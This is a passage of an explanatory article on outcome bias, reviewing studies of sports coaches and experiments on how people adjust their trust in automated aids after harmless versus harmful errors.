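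In 2015, the same three economists published a version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* about professional basketball. In more than 20,000 games, Price writes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting players after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that won by a point had almost the same win rate over their previous five games, and over their next five, as teams that lost by a point, so the result was very weak evidence of how good a team was.

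The economists also looked at the opponents' free throws, the shots awarded after a foul, over which a coach has almost no control. If the opponents made 80 per cent of them instead of 70, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starting players. The effect is small, but there should have been none. No team's opponents shoot free throws badly game after game, as they would if some coaches had their players foul the worst shooters. Betting markets also cannot predict which team will be luckier at free throws.

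In the 2011 paper, Lefgren and colleagues explain such reactions as a kind of double counting. A coach has two possible plans and uses the final points margin to judge whether the current one is better. By the ordinary rules of probability, the coach should calculate:

new odds that the plan is better = old odds × (chance of this margin if it is better ÷ chance of this margin if it is worse)

The margin already includes whether the team won or lost. A biased coach counts the result again, multiplying the updated odds in favour of the plan by some number *k*, greater than 1, after a win and dividing them by *k* after a loss. Suppose the odds should be 1.2 to 1 after a very close game, and *k* is 1.5. The coach puts them at 1.8 to 1 after a narrow win and keeps the plan, but at 0.8 to 1 after a narrow loss and drops it. With the same *k*, a coach who should think the odds are 5 to 1 keeps the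 plan either way.

The result therefore matters most to people who are already in doubt, which fits the finding that coaches of strong teams showed less bias. Users of an automated aid would make the same mistake if they already knew about an error and counted it again because the task ended badly.

The economists calculated that hasty changes cause a basketball team to lose about one extra game per season, according to BYU, where they worked. If so, coaches who want to win are acting against their own interests. But a coach can lose his job after a run of defeats. He may change the team partly to show the owners that he is doing something, in which case some of the bias may be theirs.

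In *Replication* (2023), Meier, Flepp and Franck found the bias again in men's professional basketball. They also found similar patterns in the top women's league, college basketball and American football, although the bias had weakened over time in some cases. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, found that narrow losses, compared with narrow wins, sharply lowered coaches' ratings of professional players and tripled player turnover. The bias was stronger when the ratings drew on statistics that captured less of a player's performance, as one would expect if people rely on results when they have little other information.

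According to *Outcome Bias under Pressure* (2024), a study of why football clubs dismiss their managers, most field studies of outcome bias rely on comparisons of this sort. Such comparisons show that people react too strongly to chance, but not whether they recognize it as chance. In *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, Hong and Henrich (2026) found in experiments that people tend to underestimate the role of chance in success and failure. A coach may sincerely believe that a one-point win took skill. The principals in Tilburg could hardly have believed that their agents' results took skill, because they knew the odds and that a random draw had settled the outcome.

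### The papers co-authored by Francesca Gino

Researchers also often cite work on ethical judgements by Francesca Gino and her colleagues. In *No harm, no foul*, Gino, Moore and Bazerman report six studies in which people condemned the same questionable behaviour more strongly when it happened to end badly. Sezer, Zhang, Gino and Bazerman published a 2016 paper on overcoming outcome bias. Yang and colleagues cite this line of work in their study of trust in an automated aid.

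In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard placed Gino on leave and asked for the retraction of four articles because of concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of Gino's co-authors, including Moore and Bazerman, then set up Many Co-Authors, a project that publishes information about where the data in their joint papers came from. Neither of the two articles on outcome bias was among the four, so Harvard's request does not show whether their data are sound.

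A third paper, published by Gino, Shu and Bazerman in 2010, has a different problem, which is a failed replication. Lefgren and colleagues cite the paper as further evidence of outcome bias. FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2025 attempt by Li and colleagues to repeat the paper's second study. Their main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the original result. This failure is not evidence of tampering and does not test the other two papers, but it is another reason not to rely on this work.

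The evidence for outcome bias does not depend on Gino's papers. The studies of medical decisions, investments, and coaches and players all use other data, and independent researchers have repeated both the bypass case and the basketball analysis. Without Gino's papers, there is less evidence about how results affect people's judgements of dishonest or unethical behaviour, but this matters little for automated aids, because their errors seldom raise ethical questions.

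## Trust in a memory aid after harmless and harmful errors

In the studies of physicians, investors and players, people judged other people. To find out whether people judge software the same way, Yang and colleagues chose a memory test for pictures because an aid would often be wrong, users would follow it only some of the time, and everyone would learn the result immediately.

Their 2021 paper describes its experiment as the first on how outcome bias affects trust from trial to trial, but the lead researcher had already reported the main finding in *How users adjust trust in automation* (Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto, 2016). In that study, users penalised wrong advice less if it had not harmed their final performance, as if they had partly "forgiven" it. The study also served as a pilot for the later memory test, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

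### What participants did

The 75 participants were adults with an average age of 23. Sixty took part in person, and 15 operated the experimenters' computer remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each earned $10 plus a performance bonus of $1 to $5.

Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. The researchers used 60 of these to make the test and included the other 90 to overload participants' memory. Participants then spent four minutes writing down everything they knew about four famous people. This distraction made the test hard enough that people got many answers wrong, but not so hard that they were only guessing.

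The test had 40 trials, all with the same steps:

1. The participant sees two pictures, one from the original set and one new, and chooses the one they remember. The new picture resembles either the old one beside it or another picture from the set.
2. The participant marks their confidence on a line from "I'm completely guessing" to "I'm completely certain".
3. The participant sees a reminder of their choice, along with the aid's advice to pick the left or the right picture.
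4. The participant makes a final choice, which can be the same as before or different.
5. The participant learns whether the final choice was correct.
6. The participant marks their trust in the aid on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". The researchers converted the mark to a number from 0 to 100.

Trials lasted about 13 seconds on average for in-person participants. The feedback covered only the final choice, but because there were only two pictures, participants could work out whether the aid had been right. If they rejected its advice and chose correctly, the advice had been wrong. Participants who thought about it could therefore notice the aid's harmless errors, as a test of outcome bias requires.

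Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. It was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group, which meant 12, 8 or 4 errors in 40 trials. Yang and colleagues did not go below 70 per cent because an earlier meta-analysis suggested that people may do worse with an aid below that level than with no aid.

### Eight ways a trial could go

The first choice, the advice and the final choice could each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table shows how many people had a trial with each pattern and the average change in their trust afterwards.

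| First choice | Advice | Final choice | People | Average trust adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 5 | too rare to analyse |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | too rare to analyse |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | −4.2 |

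Right advice raised trust and wrong advice lowered it, whatever else happened in the trial. Wrong advice also changed trust more than right advice did. When people started and finished with the right answer, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and right advice raised it by 1.2. When they started and finished with the wrong answer, wrong advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and right advice raised it by 1.6.

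In both rare patterns, the aid agrees with the user's first choice and the user then switches to the other picture. Hardly anybody did this, so Yang and colleagues could not compare good and bad outcomes in every situation. After wrong advice, they could compare them only for people whose first choice was right, because those who started wrong almost always finished wrong. After right advice, they could do so only for people whose first choice was wrong.

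### The cost of a harmless error

The main test of outcome bias uses the trials in which people first chose the right picture and then received wrong advice. Their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when they switched and got the answer wrong, and by 3.7 points when they kept their answer and got it right. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = .01), even though the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases.

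A harmless error therefore reduced trust by about a quarter less than a harmful one did. The loss was still about three times as large as the trust gained from a success in the matching pattern, where people also started and finished right but the aid's advice was right too. Participants noticed the harmless errors and only partly forgave them.

The difference of 1.3 points is small and uncertain. On a ten-centimetre line, it would be little more than a millimetre. Each average comes from 63 people, but the statistical test compared only the 53 who had both kinds of trial. If the average gap among those 53 was also 1.3 points, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 2.3. At the lower end, people would have hardly forgiven harmless errors, and at the upper end they would have regained nearly half of the lost trust.

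The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.36. This is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across people, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.10 for physicians in the bypass replication, which compared separate groups. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 64 per cent of people would have lost less trust after harmless errors than after harmful ones, and the other 36 per cent would have lost more.

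Yang and colleagues also planned for a larger effect than they found. They calculated that they needed at least 51 people by assuming the effect would be large. When an experiment of this size detects a smaller effect, it is more likely than a large experiment to have overestimated it. Each person's averages were also noisy, because someone whose aid was 90 per cent reliable saw only four errors. These could fall into three different patterns, so an average for one pattern could come from a single trial.

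The participants, not the researchers, determined which errors were harmless, by keeping their first answer or giving it up. They may have kept the answers they were surest of, so something other than outcome bias could explain the results.

### What a few points of trust mean

A later series of experiments, reported in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), gives some idea of how trust ratings relate to what people do next. Users also gave their own answer, saw advice from a simulated AI assistant, gave a final answer, learned who had been right and then rated their trust, this time from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Each user worked through 30 problems.

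Users were more likely to switch to advice that contradicted their first answer if they had reported higher trust after the previous problem. Across three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and the share of answers they switched was between 0.80 and 0.95. Doctors with high trust accepted 26 per cent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

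Rated trust is therefore related to whether people follow advice. But one step on this scale corresponds to ten points on the scale in the memory experiment, and the gap in trust between harmless and harmful errors was about an eighth of a step. A gap that small is unlikely to change the next decision. A more exact estimate is difficult because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled different people's answers at each level of trust. Someone who is generally keen on AI will both report more trust and follow more advice, so we cannot use the correlation to work out how much one person's behaviour changes when their trust falls by a given amount.

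### Right advice earned no bonus for a good result

If people judge an aid by results, their trust should also rise more after correct advice when the result is good. Yang and colleagues expected this but did not find it. Among people who had first chosen the wrong picture and then received correct advice, trust rose by 1.9 points if they took the advice and succeeded, and by 1.6 if they ignored it and failed, a difference that was not significant (*p* = .29). With 68 people in the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but an effect of more than about a point looks unlikely.

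The outcome thus seems to have mattered after errors, but little or not at all after successes. The asymmetry was different in König genannt Kersting's second investment experiment, where a success changed ratings more than a failure did.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been hidden by self-serving bias, the tendency to protect one's self-esteem by taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances. A participant who switched to the right picture owed the success largely to the aid, and one who ignored the advice failed largely because of their own mistaken first choice. Both explanations are unflattering, so participants who succeeded may have played down the aid's contribution to feel better about themselves, and trusted it less than it deserved.

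Self-serving bias is a possible explanation, but the experiment did not test it. Yang and colleagues proposed it after seeing the result, and they did not ask participants whom they credited or blamed. Trust also rose more when the aid saved people from a mistake than in any other pattern, so if self-serving bias reduced this gain, the gain would have been even larger without it. A more mundane possibility is that people who ignored correct advice learned just as clearly as the others that the aid had been right.

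### The contrast effect

The experiment tested a second influence on trust, the contrast effect, in which people's judgement of one thing shifts unintentionally because of something else they see before it or beside it. An average job candidate can look good after two weak ones. In a 1972 interview study by Wexley and colleagues, the two previous candidates accounted for up to 12 per cent of the variation in ratings. For someone using an automated aid, the obvious comparison is with their own performance.

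Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two more imaginary patients, Amy and Marina, who each have a painful skin lesion. A doctor concludes that only Amy has cancer. A clinical decision system concludes that both women do, and a panel of experts confirms that the system is right. The system has agreed with the doctor's correct diagnosis of Amy and caught a cancer that the doctor missed in Marina. If the contrast effect applies to automated aids, Marina's case should raise trust in the system more than Amy's.

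The equivalent comparison in the memory test covers people who gave the right final answer after correct advice. Their trust rose by 1.9 points if their first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 if it had been right. The difference is only 0.7 points, but it was significant (*p* < .001, *d* = 0.53, 70 people), so the statistical evidence for it is stronger than for outcome bias.

It is less clear that people are biased when they give an aid more credit for correcting a wrong answer than for confirming a right one. If trust concerns how far an aid helps people, as in Lee and See's definition, they may be rating how helpful the aid is, since confirming a right answer changes nothing. This is an error only if trust should depend solely on how often the aid is right.

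Contrast should also make errors more damaging to trust when the user could have managed alone. Yang and colleagues tested this in people who received wrong advice and finished with the wrong answer. Trust fell by 5.0 points if their first choice had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong, but the difference was only marginal (*p* = .07, *d* = 0.24, 58 people). It may also have little to do with contrast. People who switched from a right answer could blame the aid for the failure, while those who started wrong would have failed even without its incorrect reassurance, unless different advice had changed their minds.

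If the contrast effect is real, skilled users gain less trust than others from the same correct advice, and perhaps lose more from the same errors. Earlier research often treated people's trust in automation and their self-confidence as separate quantities, and held that people used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence. Yang and colleagues argue that the two are probably linked, because how well people do on their own affects how much their trust changes.

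### Pharmacists and diagram tools

Two experiments published in 2026 are relevant to the contrast effect after errors. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) used the same measure of trust adjustment with 50 licensed American pharmacists. The pharmacists looked at pictures of filled medicine bottles and accepted or rejected each one based on whether the pills matched the prescription. The AI assisting them was right about 79 per cent of the time. In one part of the experiment, a warning appeared only when the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's first decision. After every trial, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right.

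When the AI judged a correct drug to be the wrong one, trust fell by 18.1 points if the pharmacist had correctly accepted the bottle and by 10.8 points if the pharmacist had made the same mistake. This difference is in the same direction as the marginal result in the memory test. However, there were fewer than 30 shared mistakes, and the gap of 7.3 points could plausibly be anything from 1 to 14. The AI's false warning also interrupted pharmacists who had accepted the bottle, but not those who shared its mistake, so some of the lost trust may reflect annoyance at the interruption. Kim and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

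The pattern also did not hold when the bottle contained the wrong drug. Trust fell by an average of 9.0 points when the pharmacist had rightly rejected the bottle and the AI disagreed, and by 11.5 when both had missed the problem. That difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from a contrast effect.

Over the AI-assisted trials as a whole, an error by the AI lowered the pharmacists' trust by about 16 points and a correct judgement raised it by about 3. In the memory test, an error lowered trust by between 3.7 and 5.0 points. The pharmacists, who were doing something close to their real job, reacted to each error several times as strongly as the people in the memory test, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The 1.3-point difference between harmful and harmless errors in the memory test may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in other tasks.

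Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors on easy tasks put people off an aid more than errors on hard ones. This would be expected if people hold it against an aid when it fails at something they could have done themselves. 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

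Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen errors on hard ones, but this difference was not significant.

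Participants' stated opinions changed a little more. Relative to their earlier ratings, they expected AI to be less useful to them after easy errors than after hard ones, although this difference was significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = .036). The contrast effect in the memory test was also a change in ratings, and Yang and colleagues did not examine whether it changed how often people took the advice. Still, participants in the diagram experiment only watched the tool fail. None of them had just answered correctly themselves and then seen the AI get it wrong, which might be what bothers people.

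### Reliability and trust at the end

In the memory experiment, the average change in trust after a given pattern did not differ significantly between aids that were 70, 80 and 90 per cent reliable, though one might expect an error to reduce trust more when the aid is usually right, because it is more surprising. People's general readiness to trust automation, measured beforehand by questionnaire, made no significant difference either. Yang and colleagues therefore combined the three reliability groups for all the comparisons above.

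At the end of the experiment, trust was higher in the groups with more reliable aids. After the fortieth trial, it averaged 56.6 with the least reliable aid, 73.8 with the middle one and 81.6 with the most reliable. Each extra percentage point of reliability went with about 1.3 more points of trust. The groups ranked in the same order on two longer questionnaires, and general readiness to trust automation also predicted the final ratings. Reliability could affect final trust without affecting any single adjustment because a less reliable aid makes more errors, and the loss of trust from each one accumulates.

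The participants thus learned roughly how good their aid was. In an earlier experiment that Yang ran in Singapore with a similar memory task, people trusted very reliable aids too little and very unreliable ones too much, though their trust became better calibrated with experience, according to the MIT News article *Building better trust between humans and machines*. The 2021 experiment included no very unreliable aids, so it could not test whether people trust such aids too much.

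### Limits of the experiment

One limit Yang and colleagues name is that they measured trust after each trial with a single question, which may miss some aspects of trust. For example, the 12-item questionnaire they used at the end asks separately whether the aid is reliable, whether it is deceptive and whether its actions will do harm. A single mark on a line cannot distinguish a user who now thinks the aid is less accurate from one who is only annoyed with it. Because answering 12 items after every trial would be tiresome, they suggest developing a short questionnaire that covers more than one aspect.

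They also describe the task as fairly simple. A wrong picture cost participants at most a small part of a small bonus. They call for follow-up experiments on more demanding tasks, such as medical decisions, and suggest deliberately producing the two patterns that were too rare to analyse. This would be difficult because people would have to abandon an answer the aid had just confirmed, but it would let researchers compare good and bad outcomes after incorrect reassurance.

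The researchers excluded values more than three standard deviations from the average, which is common practice but could remove exactly the trials in which someone gave up on the aid altogether. When testing whether advice changed trust at all, they used stricter significance thresholds to correct for running several tests, but they reported no such correction for the tests of outcome bias and the contrast effect. With the same correction across those four tests, the main result on harmless errors would still be significant, but only just.

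Yang and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust rationally only up to a point. Trust rises after right advice and falls after wrong advice, as it should, but other factors affect how much. The researchers find it "disconcerting" that people partly forgive an error because the task ended well, since the aid affects the final outcome without fully determining it. Their criticism assumes that an error should reduce trust by the same amount whether the user caught it or followed it.

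## Whether the smaller loss of trust is a bias

To show that the smaller loss of trust is a bias, a study has to compare errors that differ only in how the task ended. In the memory test, the errors also differed in whether the user had followed the aid's advice. There were only two pictures, so when the aid recommended the wrong one, everyone who followed it got the answer wrong and everyone who rejected it got the answer right.

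The table shows this for the four patterns in which Yang and colleagues looked for outcome bias.

| First choice | Advice | User's response | Final choice | Average trust adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Rejected it | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Followed it | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Right | Followed it | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Rejected it | Wrong | +1.6 |

Participants' own choices produced these outcomes, whereas a roulette wheel determined the results in Baron and Hershey's gambles. The same overlap affects *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), in which trust fell after people relied on an AI that did worse than they had.

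We can use the table to roughly separate the two influences if we assume that each changes trust by the same amount after right and wrong advice. The 1.3-point gap after wrong advice is then the effect of a good outcome minus the effect of having followed the advice, and the 0.3-point gap after right advice is the sum of the two effects. A good outcome would therefore add 0.8 points to trust, and following the advice would subtract 0.5. The assumption is doubtful because errors change trust more than successes do. Still, the results could include an outcome effect smaller than 1.3 points, and following the advice could have hidden a similar effect when the advice was right.

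### More trust to lose

People are more likely to follow advice when they trust the aid, so those who followed wrong advice may have had more trust to lose. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people watched a robot clear a table and could stop it. The more they trusted the robot, the more trust they seemed to lose when it failed, and the less they gained when it succeeded.

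Yang and colleagues compared the same 53 people after both kinds of error, so the gap does not arise simply because trusting people followed the aid and sceptical people ignored it. But each person's trust also varies from trial to trial, and they report no comparison of the two kinds of error when trust was equal just beforehand.

We can estimate how much this might matter from a model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). It describes trust with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. Each success by the robot raises *α* and each failure raises *β*:

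expected trust = *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*)

If *α* is 7 and *β* is 3, expected trust is 0.70, and a failure that adds 1 to *β* lowers it by 0.064. If both numbers are 5, expected trust is 0.50, and the same failure lowers it by 0.045. For a given amount of experience, the loss is proportional to the trust a person had before the failure. The model does not include how the task ended, but it still predicts that people lose more trust after errors they followed, if they trusted the aid more at the time.

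Higher trust beforehand would explain the whole gap only if trust were about 35 per cent higher before followed errors than before rejected ones, for instance 74 points and 55. This seems a large difference for one person in a nine-minute test, where an average error lowered trust by 5 points at most, so higher trust beforehand probably explains only part of the gap. Timing could also contribute, because in the model a single failure matters less as people gain experience. If people mostly followed the aid's early errors and rejected its later ones, the followed errors would lower trust more.

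### Regret, blame and inattention

Baron and Hershey discuss regret as a possible source of outcome bias. According to regret theory, people compare what happened with what would have happened if they had chosen differently, as an investor does when a stock they decided not to buy goes up. Someone who gives up a right answer on the aid's advice can easily imagine having kept it. In the memory test, this comparison was unpleasant for everyone who had followed wrong advice and pleasant for everyone who had rejected it, and the feeling may have affected how they rated the aid.

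They may also have blamed the aid to avoid blaming themselves. *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), a preliminary study, found that people blamed themselves less for following a wrong suggestion from a computer than one from a person. The other negative emotions it measured, including some that usually go with a sense of responsibility, did not differ significantly.

People who blame themselves less do not necessarily blame the computer more. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people assigned responsibility for choices that somebody had made after receiving advice. Higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser. When the decision maker had followed selfish advice, the average score was 35.7 for an AI adviser and 37.8 for a human one. When the decision maker had defied the advice, it made no difference whether the adviser was an AI or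 a human. So people shifted slightly less responsibility to the AI, which gives little support to the idea that AI is an especially convenient scapegoat. Neither study measured whether people trust an aid less after following its error than after rejecting it.

If regret or blame caused the gap, Yang and colleagues could still be right to call it outcome bias, since a bad outcome may lower people's opinion of the advice through these feelings. Higher trust beforehand is a more serious problem for their interpretation because it could produce a gap even if nobody cared about the outcome.

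Inattention could also produce a smaller loss of trust, because participants had to work out for themselves whether the aid had been right. Someone who had just switched to the aid's picture and got it wrong could hardly miss the aid's mistake, but someone who had kept their own correct answer might have moved on without thinking about the aid. If participants overlooked about a quarter of the harmless errors and lost 5.0 points of trust after each of the others, the average loss would be the 3.7 points that Yang and colleagues found, without anyone having forgiven an error.

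### When outcomes are a good guide

In *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?* (1992), Hershey and Baron complained that researchers had not shown judging by outcomes to be a bias. Lipshitz's 1989 study illustrates the problem. Israeli officers evaluated four versions of a military decision, in which the decision maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation required, and either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified. As in the case of the nurse and the bed railing, this was a mistake only if they already knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known.

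Lipshitz replied that this criticism relied on "a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent". Here, that fallacy is arguing that because good decisions lead to good results, a good result must have come from a good decision. A good result doesn't prove that the decision was good, but it makes that more likely, as long as good decisions succeed more often than bad ones.

Suppose an aid gives right advice 80 per cent of the time. Tasks end well 90 per cent of the time after right advice and 50 per cent of the time after wrong advice. A user who sees only the outcome should put the chance that the advice was right at 88 per cent after a good outcome and 44 per cent after a bad one, so the user should take the outcome into account. If the user then learns that the advice was wrong, the chance falls to zero after either outcome, and the outcome gives no further information about whether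 that advice was right.

Participants in the memory test could work out whether the advice was right, so they did not need the outcome as a clue. If trust means belief in the aid's accuracy, a harmless error should reduce trust as much as a harmful one. Under that definition, any difference in lost trust that remains after accounting for earlier trust and overlooked errors is a bias.

### Errors that users can catch

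Trust in Lee and See's sense depends on how much an aid helps, and an accurate aid can help some users more than others. Suppose a user would answer 60 of 100 two-choice questions correctly alone, and an aid is right 80 per cent of the time regardless of whether the user is. The aid will give the right answer to 32 of the 40 questions the user got wrong, and the wrong answer to 12 of the 60 the user got right. A user who accepts all 32 corrections and catches 9 of the 12 errors scores 89. A user who also accepts all 32 corrections but catches only 3 of the errors scores 83. The same aid therefore adds 29 right answers for the first user and 23 for the second.

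Catching an aid's error gives a person some evidence that they will catch similar errors in future, whereas following the error suggests that they will miss them. Someone who rates an aid by how much it is likely to help can therefore reasonably lower their rating less for an error they caught. By this reasoning, the participants might even have been too harsh on harmless errors, which mattered only as a sign of other errors they might not catch.

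Participants in the memory test rated only how far they trusted the aid, so they could have had either meaning in mind. One of the questionnaires at the end partly distinguished the two meanings. It had separate questions about how far they trusted the aid to respond accurately and how far they could count on it to do its job. But participants had seen all 40 trials by then, so their answers cannot show how they reacted to one kind of error.

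Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that people are more lenient about errors they can catch. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either the easy trials or the difficult ones. In another, it either missed targets or gave false alarms, on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people who had seen it fail only on difficult ones. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall.

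Users are best able to catch errors on easy trials, so if they cared mainly about avoiding harm, these errors should have reduced their trust less. *Learning From the Slips of Others* attributes the greater loss of trust to salience, because an aid's mistake stands out when people could easily have done the task themselves. The users may also have inferred that an aid that fails on easy targets must be even worse at difficult ones, which is sensible reasoning about a person but can be wrong about a machine.

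Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this inference with school mathematics problems. An early version of ChatGPT solved 82 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, and it was no more likely to solve the problems that people found easy than the ones they found hard. Participants still lowered their expectations of it more after it failed on an easy problem than after a hard one. They were paid to predict its performance, so they were not just expressing annoyance.

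Dreyfuss and Raux also showed about 900 current or expecting parents mistakes made by a parenting chatbot. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or might recommend a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one was less like anything a reasonable person would say. Trust fell 75 per cent more after the stranger mistakes, and 39 per cent of the parents who saw them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the other mistakes. An answer about baby food is unlikely to mislead anyone shopping for a car seat, so the parents cannot have been judging the mistakes only by the harm they might do.

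The evidence from other tasks is less clear. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), three systems for classifying sentences each made eight mistakes in 30, and people thought the one that failed on easy sentences was the least accurate. But some of them may not have noticed the mistakes on harder sentences. People tended to agree with the system on sentences that were impossible to classify, even though it got most of those wrong. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, errors on easy tasks did not lower people's bids for the AI tool significantly more than errors on hard tasks did. An exploratory analysis found such a difference among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but only when the tool had failed on five of the ten diagrams.

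Madhavan and colleagues found that an aid's errors reduce trust more when the task is easy. People in the memory test probably kept their own answer most often when they remembered the picture well, so the harmless errors would have been mostly errors on easy pictures. If the same effect occurred there, those errors should have reduced trust more than the others, but they reduced it less. Whatever made people more lenient may therefore have had a larger effect than the 1.3-point gap.

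### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To isolate the effect of the outcome, researchers would have to hold constant whether the user followed the advice, tell the user clearly that the advice was wrong, and then let chance decide the outcome. They could do this with a small change to the memory test. After the final choice, the screen would show whether the aid had been right. Participants who had followed wrong advice would then watch a die roll, lose two dollars on an odd number and nothing on an even one, and rate the aid afterward.

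The lucky and unlucky followers would have received the same kind of advice, responded to it in the same way and known the same facts. Because the roll is random, their trust beforehand would also have been the same on average. The roll gives no information about how accurate the aid is or how well the user catches its errors, so lower trust among the unlucky followers would be outcome bias. If the two groups gave the same ratings, the gap in the memory test would probably have come from following the advice or from something associated with following it. A similar roll for people who had rejected the wrong advice would show whether luck matters when the user has caught the error.

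A separate version could randomly require some participants to follow the advice and others to reject it, which would keep differences in earlier trust from distorting the measured effect of following it. But people may feel little regret about a choice they were forced to make, so this version could not replace the one in which they choose freely. In both versions, it would help to ask participants how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right, and how many more questions they expect to answer correctly with the aid than without it. A user who is lenient only because they can catch the aid's errors should change only the second estimate.

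The experiment would also need to be larger than the original. If the effect is as large as in the memory test, researchers would need about 60 people, each experiencing both outcomes, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the effect is half that size, they would need about 240.

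## When an aid wrongly confirms the user's mistake

In the memory test, only one person abandoned a wrong answer after the aid confirmed it, so Yang and colleagues could not compare good and bad outcomes for this kind of error. Yang then helped design an experiment around it. In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that this error reduced trust in the aid far more than a simpler error did, and they took this as further evidence of outcome bias.

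### The pharmacist and the third drug

Kim and colleagues imagine a pharmacist, Sarah, who has to fill a patient's bottle with medication X but fills it with medication Z by mistake. An AI system then scans the bottle to check her work and misidentifies the pills. If it identifies them as medication Y, it raises an alarm because the prescription is not for Y, and Sarah will probably look again and find her mistake despite the system's error. If it identifies them as medication X, it approves the bottle, and the patient may get the wrong drug. The researchers call the first case "simply incorrect" and the second "incorrect reassurance".

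Sarah's system checks what she has done, whereas the system that misjudged Mark and Brian assessed the patients, as a doctor would. Her system can therefore wrongly reassure her only if she has already made a mistake. Kim and colleagues compare this to the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes and harm gets through when the holes line up.

An aid's errors may coincide with its user's more often than chance would suggest. If a system confused every drug with every other equally often, it would rarely mistake the wrong pills for the prescribed drug. But in the pill-recognition system that Kim and colleagues tested on 50 pharmacists in 2024, 93 per cent of the errors involved drugs of the same colour and shape. People presumably mix up similar pills too, so the system may be worst at catching the mistakes that pharmacists are most likely to make.

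### Sixty rotated shapes

The experiment used drawings of three-dimensional objects instead of pills. Thirty-five students, who earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $10, each completed 60 trials. In each trial, they looked at a reference object and had 15 seconds to find the same object, rotated, among five pictures. Two of the wrong pictures showed the reference object's mirror image and two showed other objects. After rating their confidence, participants saw which object the aid had recognised in the picture they had chosen. They then clicked "I was right" or "I was wrong", saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the aid.

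The aid recognised the chosen object correctly in 70 per cent of trials and misidentified it as something else in 20 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent, it identified the choice as the reference object, whatever the participant had chosen. This was an incorrect reassurance only when the participant had chosen the wrong object. Each person could receive only about six incorrect reassurances, and four people received none.

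Participants won or lost two points for their first answer and another two for their final one. Someone whose first answer was wrong could break even by correcting it, but lost four points by keeping it. The table compares the two kinds of error after a wrong first answer.

| | Simple error | Incorrect reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| People who experienced it | 35 | 31 |
| Average trust adjustment | −0.8 | −7.0 |
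| Final answers that were right | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time taken over the final answer | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Confidence in the first answer, out of 100 | 42.6 | 52.0 |

When the aid wrongly confirmed a mistake, participants kept their wrong answer about three times out of four, and they decided more quickly. They had also been somewhat more confident in these answers before seeing the aid's response. That difference was not quite significant (*p* = .07), but it may explain a little of their reluctance to reconsider.

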